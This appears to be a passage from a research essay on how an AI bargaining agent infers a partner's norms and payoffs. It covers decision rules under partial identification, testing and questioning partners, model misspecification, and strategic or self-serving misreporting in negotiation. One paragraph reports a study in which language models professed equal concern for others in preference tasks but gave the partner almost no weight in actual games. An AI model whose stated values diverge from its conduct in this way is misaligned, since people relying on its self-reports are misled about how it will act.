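The proposer considers two models of the responder. In one, the responder mainly cares about fairness (F = 0.15, I = 0.05), and in the other, about its reputation (F = 0.05, I = 0.15). F + I is 0.2 in both, so the models predict the same response to every offer. The proposer's probabilities for the two models therefore won't change, no matter how many games it watches between the responder and other people.

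Then the proposer meets the responder in a game that both know to be the last. Reputation no longer matters, so the responder accepts anything above F. In reality F is 0.15. A proposer that started with a probability of 0.9 for the reputation model considers two offers:

- Just above 0.05: the proposer keeps about 0.95 if the responder accepts, which it thinks has a probability of 0.9. The expected payoff is about 0.855.
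- Just above 0.15: the responder accepts under both models, so the proposer keeps about 0.85 for certain.

The proposer makes the lower offer, and the responder refuses it. The proposer has given up a sure 0.85 for an expected advantage of 0.005. If it had started with equal probabilities, it would have made the higher offer and got a deal. The lower offer has the higher expected payoff only when the probability it assigns to the reputation model exceeds about 89.5%.

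Clifton is mainly worried about catastrophic conflict between AI systems, and argues that identification is harder in strategic settings than it is when only one person's preferences are being inferred. Each party may need a model of the other's model of it, so more explanations fit the same behavior, and some parties deliberately hide their reasons.

The partner that takes a third can cause the same kind of failure. Suppose a third party now promises the partner 30 units if the talks fail, and the agent still has no outside option. Egalitarian and weighted Nash partners would accept 50 of the 90 units, but a Nash partner would accept no less than 57.7. Leaving noise aside, an offer of 57.7 is enough under all four explanations and leaves the agent 32.3. An offer of 50 leaves the agent 40 if the partner accepts and nothing if it refuses, so it is better on average if the agent is more than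 about 81% sure (32.3/40) that 50 is enough.

If the agent starts out 90% sure, it offers 50. A Nash partner refuses and takes its 30 from the third party. The agent loses the 32.3 units it could have kept, and the partner is 27.7 units worse off than with the deal. Watching the partner split a thousand pies beforehand couldn't have lowered the agent's 90% confidence.

### Averaging or guarding against the worst

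The rule in step 4 averages over the explanations, so the agent's offer can depend on a prior that the data never correct. *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified* (Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide, 2022) describes this as the main weakness of averaging when payoffs are only partly identified. Two agents with the same unlimited data can make different offers because one started with a prior of 75% and the other with 85%.

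Alternatively, the agent could ignore the probabilities and choose the offer with the best worst case. Offering 50 might leave it with nothing, while 57.7 guarantees it 32.3, so it offers 57.7. If the partner would have accepted 50, the agent has given up 7.7 units more than it needed to.

This rule is very sensitive to which explanations are on the list. Suppose the agent adds a partner that insists on 80 units, however unlikely that is. It now has to offer 80 and keep only 10 to be sure of a deal. Minimising regret is less extreme. Regret is the difference between what the agent gets and what it could have got if it had known the truth:

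| Offer | Regret if 50 is enough | Regret if the partner wants 57.7 | Regret if the partner wants 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 32.3 | 10 |
| 57.7 | 7.7 | 0 | 10 |
| 80 | 30 | 22.3 | 0 |

The largest regret is 32.3 for an offer of 50, 10 for an offer of 57.7 and 30 for an offer of 80. An agent that chooses among these offers to minimise its largest regret therefore stays with 57.7.

Regret doesn't always give one clear answer. If the agent drops the unlikely partner that wants 80 from consideration and can choose at random, it can reduce its largest expected regret from 7.7 to about 6.2 by offering 50 about 19% of the time. For a class of policy decisions, *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) shows that infinitely many rules minimise the largest regret when the unidentified part is large enough relative to sampling error. Two of these rules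 can recommend different actions for the same data.

Christensen and colleagues propose a compromise that averages over what the data can reveal and guards against the worst case for everything else. Ordinary deals reduce an agent's uncertainty about the share its partner usually takes, and the agent would average over the uncertainty that remains. It would then choose the offer with the smallest worst-case loss or regret across the explanations that fit that share. More data would make the rule more precise, and the agent's prior on the norm would have no effect.

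An agent that uses a worst-case rule must also decide whether to apply it before or after a test. Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, gives an example in which the order matters. A new policy is equally likely to help or harm. The decision maker doesn't know how large the effect will be but assumes its expected size is the same either way. Before any data arrive, approving the policy has an expected loss of zero under every belief the decision maker considers. But if the decision maker works out the worst case separately for each possible result of a study, the average worst-case loss is above zero, and it grows as the study becomes more accurate.

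This happens because the worst case after good news is a small benefit and the worst case after bad news is a large harm, a combination the decision maker had ruled out at the start. Lim concludes that decision makers should apply the worst case after seeing the data only if, roughly speaking, their beliefs can vary freely within each group of possibilities that the data can't separate. An agent whose assumptions link those groups should choose its plan before the test.

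None of these rules includes the partner's losses. A failed deal leaves the two sides with 30 units between them instead of 90, while an offer that is too generous only moves units from one side to the other. If the agent cared equally about both sides' units, it would offer 57.7 no matter how sure it was that 50 would be enough.

### Testing

A test helps only if it could change the agent's offer. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that offering 50 is enough and that it must offer 57.7. Without a test, it offers 57.7. A perfect test would let it offer 7.7 units less half the time, so the test is worth about 3.9 units per negotiation. The value peaks at a little over 6 units when the agent is 81% sure that 50 is enough, because it then has no preference between the two offers. At 99%, the test is worth about 0.3 units.

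A test is also more valuable when the agent expects more negotiations with the same partner. An agent that expects to meet the partner only once might reasonably skip a test that lowers its payoff by 5 units, but one that expects ten similar deals should usually run it.

An agent can use an offer as a test. At even odds, it could offer 50 in the first deal and raise the offer to 57.7 in later ones if the partner refuses. This pays off on average if there are at least five deals and the partner doesn't hold a grudge, but it would be a bad gamble in a one-off negotiation.

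Noise affects which offer is most informative. An egalitarian partner that wants 50, give or take 2 units, will refuse an offer of 50 half the time, so a refusal at most doubles the odds of the Nash explanation. An offer of 54 lies between the two predictions. The egalitarian partner refuses it about 2% of the time and the Nash partner about 97% of the time, so either answer changes the odds by a factor of more than 30.

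Tests like these experiment on a partner in real negotiations, and the partner may bear some of the losses. An agent might learn as much from the gamble and the cap without risking a deal.

### Asking

The simplest approach is to ask the partner what it considers fair and treat the answer as another noisy observation. Suppose egalitarian partners say they want equal gains 80% of the time, and the other three types say so 20% of the time. That answer would raise the probability that the partner is egalitarian from 25% to 57%.

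That calculation assumes that what partners say is related to how they bargain. Abels and colleagues tested a similar assumption in three language models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. They first measured the models' preferences with ten established tasks and five of their own, such as choosing how to divide money. In these tasks, all three models gave about equal weight to their own payoff and the other player's. The models then played three games in which their interests partly conflicted with those of a scripted partner. In every game, the models' estimated weight on the partner's payoff was close to zero.

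Preferences estimated from one game still helped to predict choices in the others. An agent trying to predict how such a partner will bargain may therefore learn more from watching it in another strategic situation than from a questionnaire. When the researchers told the models what to value, the estimates from both the tasks and the games broadly followed the instructions, so part of the gap may arise because models lack clear instructions about what to prioritise.

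Questions about facts could be more useful than questions about values. If the agent asks how much storage the partner has or what price the partner can resell for, the agent may be able to check the answer, and the answer limits which utilities are plausible. The partner has a reason to lie if it expects a false answer to get it a better deal.

### What if the list is wrong?

The 99.4% probability for the Nash explanation assumes that one of the four listed explanations is correct. The list leaves out, for example, a partner that takes less because the agent is a friend. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) deals with a similar omission in models of how people interpret each other. If Alice and Bob walk to a food truck together, a standard model infers that each wanted several dishes and that sharing was an efficient way to get them. The researchers add the pair's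 relationship to the model as another possible reason for their behavior.

A complete list would create a different problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation and wants to know what the person values. They describe the person by a reward function, which contains the values, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. Any reward function fits the behaviour, because there is always a planner that would turn it into that behaviour.

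Scientists usually deal with such cases by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. Applied to the partner, they would include these:

- The partner values nothing and takes a third out of habit.
- The partner values doing exactly what it does, for its own sake.
- The partner hates doing exactly what it does and always chooses what it hates most.

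More generally, reversing the sign of both the values and the planner leaves the behaviour the same and adds almost no complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann prove these results for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. They also argue informally that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones, because human judgements about rationality are intricate and variable.

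In bargaining, the norm corresponds to the planner because it turns utilities into offers. The outside-option and cap tests depend on the agent's assumption that its partner's norm and utility stay the same from one test to the next. A partner could be egalitarian with utility 2y until somebody makes it an outside offer, and then switch to a Nash norm with utility √y. It would be expected to take 30, then 57.7, then 30 again, just like the Nash partner. The agent excludes this partner because it seems contrived, but the observations can't justify excluding it.

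Armstrong and Mindermann call such choices normative assumptions, and they don't think the result makes the problem hopeless. People regularly agree about each other's motives, so they must share such assumptions. Fairly modest ones might be enough. If the agent assumes that the partner prefers more units to fewer, it can rule out all three absurd explanations.

With enough structure, an observer can infer two unknowns at once. *Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making* (Cao, Wu and Xu, 2024) gives conditions under which an investor's known spending and investment plans determine both the investor's utility functions and how the investor discounts the future. The result assumes that the investor chooses optimally and that the observer knows how the market behaves, but an agent rarely knows so much about a negotiation.

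### Small errors in the model

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that an agent inferring a reward function from behaviour can be far from right even when its assumptions are nearly right. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the largest possible difference. If the agent is even slightly wrong about how much a person discounts the future, the inferred reward function can be 0.5 away from the true one, which makes the two nearly unrelated. This holds for all three standard models of how people turn rewards into behaviour.

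Skalse and Abate also prove that tiny errors in the observed behaviour can lead to large errors in the inferred rewards. That proof relies on people who are almost indifferent between all outcomes. All their results concern one decision maker acting alone, so they don't carry over directly to bargaining.

Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, try to recover every set of payoffs that could explain how two players behave, instead of choosing one. If a player never uses one of its two moves, that move may be much worse for the player than the other, or just as good. But if the player is in an exact equilibrium and uses the move even once in a million rounds, the two moves must be equally good. No realistic amount of data distinguishes "never" from "once in a million", yet the two cases allow very different payoffs. The problem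 becomes manageable if players use each move either reasonably often or never, or if the observer allows for approximately optimal play.

If players choose imperfectly, the amount of randomness in their choices is also unknown. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, estimate it together with the payoffs. A careful player with little at stake behaves like an erratic player with a lot at stake, so the data determine only the ratio of payoffs to randomness. The researchers therefore assume an overall size for the payoffs, and even if that size is wrong, they still recover the relative importance of different payoffs correctly. The agent in the pie example avoids this problem because it measures noise in units of the good and can estimate that noise from repeated ordinary splits.

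For the partner that takes a third, the assumption most likely to fail is that it responds fully to its outside option. In the experiments by Anbarci and Feltovich, people responded about half as much as theory predicts. Suppose a Nash partner with utility √y does the same. An outside option of 30 then raises its share from 30 to 43.9 instead of 57.7. Because 43.9 is closer to the 50 predicted by the egalitarian and weighted Nash explanations than to 57.7, an agent that started with equal probabilities would favour those two explanations by more than a hundred million to one.

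The agent has a warning sign, since 43.9 is three standard deviations from even the best prediction on its list. Suppose it then adds a second version of each explanation, in which the partner responds half as strongly, and gives all eight versions the same prior. From the same observation, it now assigns a probability of about 86% to the partner having either the Nash or the Kalai–Smorodinsky norm. The agent is much less certain than before, but it now favours the pair that includes the partner's actual norm.

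## Can a partner disguise its payoffs as a norm?

All the inferences so far have assumed that the partner applies its real norm to its real payoffs. A partner that knows the agent is watching may do neither. Suppose the agent will propose the Nash split of 90 units, based on whatever it has come to believe about the partner, and gets nothing without a deal:

- Hidden diminishing returns: a partner with utility √y would get 30 units. If it passes for a partner that values every unit equally, it gets 45.
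- Invented outside option: a partner that really does value every unit equally would get 45. If it convinces the agent that somebody else has offered it 30, it gets 60.

The partner can also claim to hold whichever norm suits its payoffs. If it has room for only 45 units, it gets 30 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and 45 under the Nash solution, so it might argue that deals nobody would sign are irrelevant to fairness. If it fears a loss of 30, it gets 30 under the Nash solution and 38.6 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, so it might argue that those deals do matter. An agent that accepts any reasonable norm its partner claims to hold is easy to exploit, like the norm-adaptive agents in the coin game.

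### Why bargainers hide their caution

Kıbrıs reports that Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that a bargainer does better against a more risk-averse opponent under both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. Under the Nash solution, this happens because one more unit raises a more risk-averse party's utility gain by a smaller proportion.

Both sides have the same incentive to hide their caution. Kıbrıs illustrates this with a game in which the two parties to the tariff negotiation report their utilities and the Nash solution sets the tariff. For the pie of 90, the partner's share would be:

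| | Agent reports utility x | Agent reports utility √x |
|---|---|---|
| Partner reports utility y | 45 | 60 |
| Partner reports utility √y | 30 | 45 |

Each side does better by reporting linear utility, whatever the other side reports. *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) shows more generally that, under the Nash solution, each party does best to report the least risk-averse utility it can credibly claim. When there is only one good, the parties then split it equally.

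This assumes that nobody can claim to enjoy risk, though such a claim could backfire. If the partner reported a utility of y² and the agent reported x, the Nash solution would be a coin flip for the whole pie. A partner whose real utility is √y would value that coin flip only as much as 22.5 units for certain.

If both sides play this game well, the agent can't use their deals to learn about the partner's diminishing returns, because every Nash pair without outside options splits the pie 45/45. A partner that settles for 30 units is probably either not trying to mislead anyone or trying and failing. When the agent knew that neither side had an outside option, a partner that always took 60 units revealed quite a lot about its norm. If the partner could have invented an outside option, an ordinary Nash norm could also explain that share.

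### When caution pays

A bargainer can also gain by seeming more risk-averse than it is. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, studied deals that might leave a party worse off than no deal. A more risk-averse party needs better terms to accept such a deal. Osborne finds a similar incentive in a model where each side waits for the other to give in and neither knows the other's attitude to risk.

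Van Damme and Lang give an example of a risky deal. Two people must allocate an indivisible dollar, and each gets 25 cents if they fail to agree. They can agree on a lottery, but a cautious person finds the certain 25 cents relatively attractive. If the cautious person has utility √x and the other has utility x, the Nash solution gives the cautious person a 62.5% chance of winning the dollar.

When attitudes to risk are private, both people have a reason to exaggerate their caution. If both are known to prefer an even lottery to disagreement, any symmetric procedure that always reaches a deal must give each of them a 50% chance, whatever they report.

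### Several goods

When the parties divide several goods, they can also misreport how much of one good they would give up for another, and no single report is best whatever the other side does. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) analyzes this misreporting game for a class of solutions including Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky. It proves that the game has equilibria in which the parties end up with what they would have had if each had received half of every good and then traded at market prices.

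Suppose there are 90 apples and 90 pears. In such a market, the partner would spend two thirds of its budget on apples and the rest on pears, and the agent would do the reverse. Apples and pears would then cost the same, and the partner would end up with 60 apples and 30 pears. In the corresponding equilibrium of the misreporting game, both sides report that they value an apple and a pear equally, which matches the market prices but not either side's tastes.

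*Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) extends this result to parties that start with goods of their own, where it holds for every bargaining rule that is efficient and never leaves anyone worse off than without a deal. If the parties report linear utilities in equilibrium, the possible outcomes depend on their real tastes but not on the rule, so the agent couldn't tell a Nash norm from a Kalai–Smorodinsky norm from the outcomes. Other equilibria may be inefficient.

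Announcing norms instead of utilities doesn't necessarily help. Kıbrıs's survey describes a game, analysed by van Damme in 1986, in which each side announces a bargaining rule. If the two rules call for different deals, neither side can get more than its own rule gave it, and the parties apply their rules again to the deals that remain. For a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both sides to announce the Nash solution. In that game, a partner's announcement of the Nash solution would therefore be no evidence that the partner believes in it as a norm.

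### Private disagreement payoffs

The invented offer of 30 works only if the agent responds to claims it can't check. If the parties' disagreement payoffs are unrelated, a procedure that always reaches an efficient deal can't respond to such claims, for the reason given in the earlier discussion of the feared loss. One might hope to do better when the payoffs are related. If the partner tends to have a good alternative when the agent has a bad one, the agent can use its own situation as evidence about whether the partner's claim is true.

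Van Damme and Lang prove that misreporting disagreement payoffs doesn't help two parties who divide a fixed total, as long as every combination of disagreement payoffs is possible. One side loses whatever the other gains by its report. Each side can guarantee itself a certain amount by choosing its reports well, and the two amounts add up to the total, so neither side can expect more than its own amount, whatever its true disagreement payoff is. The result can fail when there are three or more parties, or when the total utility depends on which efficient deal they choose.

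An egalitarian norm makes matters worse. Van Damme and Lang require that each side, knowing only its own disagreement payoff, always expects the same gain as the other. Suppose the partner may or may not have an offer of 30, the agent has none, and neither has money for side payments:

1. The agent has only one expected gain, and the partner's must equal it with or without the offer. A partner with the offer must therefore end up 30 units better off than one without it.
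2. A partner without the offer would then want to claim one. The only way to stop it is to let the talks fail whenever the partner claims an offer, because then only a partner with a real offer gets the 30.
3. A partner with a real offer now gains nothing from bargaining. Since all expected gains must be equal, nobody else can gain anything either.

More generally, if the disagreement payoffs are unrelated, the talks must fail except possibly when both sides have their worst alternatives. An agent that tries to guarantee equal gains but can't check its partner's claims may end up with no deal.

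### Sincere self-interest

A partner can also adopt a convenient norm without lying. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews evidence that people judge fairness in their own favour and that this bias causes negotiations to fail. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes a study by Messick and Sentis in which participants heard that one person had earned $25 for 7 hours of work and had to name fair pay for another who had worked 10. Those who had worked the 10 hours themselves said $35.24 on average, close to the same hourly rate. Those who had worked 7 said $30.29, about halfway between equal pay and the same hourly rate.

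Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues also ran experiments on a lawsuit over a traffic accident. Both sides read the same 27 pages and guessed what a judge had awarded the plaintiff. On average, plaintiffs' guesses were almost twice as high as defendants'. Accurate guesses earned a reward, so the participants had little reason to lie.

*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes the 1995 experiment, in which some participants learned which side they were on before reading the case and others only afterwards. Those who knew their side while reading settled less often. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) reports a replication that found a much smaller effect in the same direction. Hippel and Hoeppner consider the replication successful, but their Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured a model with no effect. The size of the bias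 is therefore quite uncertain.

Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) also linked the bias to costly disputes. In *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, they found that the more biased two negotiators' judgements were, the longer their simulated strikes lasted. Outside the laboratory, it is harder to tell bias from strategy. Teachers' unions and school boards named districts they considered comparable to their own, but Autor notes that their answers may have been strategic.

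Self-interest can also affect which principle of justice people choose. In *Self-interest and fairness* (Rodriguez-Lara and Moreno-Garrido, 2012), two people earned money at different rates for their effort, and one of them then divided the total. Those who divided the money tended to choose whichever principle gave them the most. This is a problem for methods that compare someone's choices across situations to find a single underlying ideal.

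This flexibility may have limits. *Self-serving biases and public justifications in trust games* discusses a hypothesis by Xiao and Bicchieri that people favour a convenient norm when they can publicly justify it as reasonable. A partner that values each unit at 2 would get all 90 units under the utilitarian solution, but it might find the Nash solution easier to defend.

### What this does to the prior

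If people's norms tend to favour them, an agent shouldn't treat norms and payoffs as independent, even if it is right about how common each of them is. Suppose half of all partners value each unit at 2 and half at 1/2. The egalitarian solution gives the first group 30 units and the second group 60, while the Nash solution gives both 45. A self-serving bias would therefore make the Nash norm more common in the first group. Out of 100 partners, there might be:

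| Partner's payoffs | Egalitarian norm | Nash norm |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit is worth 2 | 30 | 20 |
| Each unit is worth 1/2 | 50 | 0 |

The agent knows that 80% of partners are egalitarian, and it learns that this partner values each unit at 2. If it assumes that a partner's norm is independent of its payoffs, it gives an offer of 30 an 80% chance of success and an expected payoff of 0.8 × 60 = 48, which seems better than offering 45 and keeping 45 for certain. But only 60% of partners with that valuation are egalitarian, so the offer of 30 earns 36 on average, and 40% of the talks fail.

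The correlation can also help an agent that knows about it. In this population, a partner that sincerely holds a Nash norm must value each unit at 2. An agent that assumed independence would give that valuation a probability of only 50%.

A more serious problem is that the partner's norm may change when the agent changes the partner's payoffs, which violates the exclusion restriction behind the outside-option tests. Suppose each unit is worth 1 to both sides. When the partner has an outside offer of 30, it thinks both sides should recover their outside options before halving the rest, and asks for 60. When the agent has the outside offer, the partner thinks outside options are irrelevant, and asks for 45 rather than the 30 it would ask for under the first norm.

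The agent could detect a norm that depends on who benefits by giving each side the same outside option in turn. The agent's own outside option did not help distinguish the four explanations of why a partner takes a third, but it can help here.

### Making lies harder

The most direct remedy is proof, such as a written offer of 30. A partner that can show such an offer has a reason to do so, so its silence suggests that it has nothing useful to show. But the agent can't tell from silence whether the partner has no alternative or fears a loss. A real offer may also be worth less to the partner than it seems, for example if the partner collected it only to use in the negotiation.

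When a partner can't prove its claim, the agent can make the claim risky. If a partner claims an offer of 30 units, the agent could break off the talks a quarter of the time and give the partner 60 units otherwise. A partner without an offer would then expect 0.75 × 60 = 45 units from lying, the same as from telling the truth. A partner with a real offer would expect 45 + 0.25 × 30 = 52.5 units, because it could take that offer if the talks ended.

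This leaves the agent expecting only 22.5 units from a partner with a real offer, compared with 30 if it could verify the offer. The failures also waste 15 units on average. Once the talks have failed, both sides would rather resume them. Van Damme and Lang think this makes such procedures unattractive, since parties who expect to renegotiate may not agree to them. If the partner expects the talks to resume, it again benefits from lying.

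When a partner gives up a payoff, its motive can also be unclear. The refusals in Clifton's ultimatum game, for example, could come from a dislike of unfairness or from a concern for reputation.

The agent could instead observe its partner in situations where the partner has nothing to gain, as in the spectator experiments, or ask it to state a norm before it knows which side it will be on. The second approach resembles the experiment in which people read the case before learning their roles, and it should reduce both sincere bias and lying. But a partner that expects the agent to use its answer in a later negotiation still has something to gain, and can choose its answer accordingly.

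Rewards for accuracy work when the agent can check the answer, as with the judge's award. Nobody can look up the partner's utility function, but the agent can use the partner's answers about gambles to determine what the partner receives. The agent asks what guaranteed amount is worth as much to the partner as a coin flip between 0 and 100 units, then draws a random number in that range. If the number is higher than the partner's answer, the partner gets that many units. Otherwise, it gets the coin flip.

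The truthful answer for a partner with utility √y is 25. If it says 50 to make its utility look linear, it loses only when the number falls between 25 and 50, which lowers its expected utility by about 0.27. Getting 45 units instead of 30 in the later negotiation adds 1.23, so the partner gains far more from the lie than it loses. To make this lie unprofitable, the agent would have to offer a coin flip over about 2,000 units to learn how to divide 90. Even then, the partner would gain from exaggerating slightly, because an answer very close to the truth barely lowers its expected utility.

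Rewards also don't remove sincere bias, as the guesses about the judge's award showed. Babcock and colleagues had more success by asking half of their 49 pairs of business students to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. Only 4% of those pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. In earlier research, telling negotiators about the bias had made no difference, because they expected it in the other side but not in themselves.
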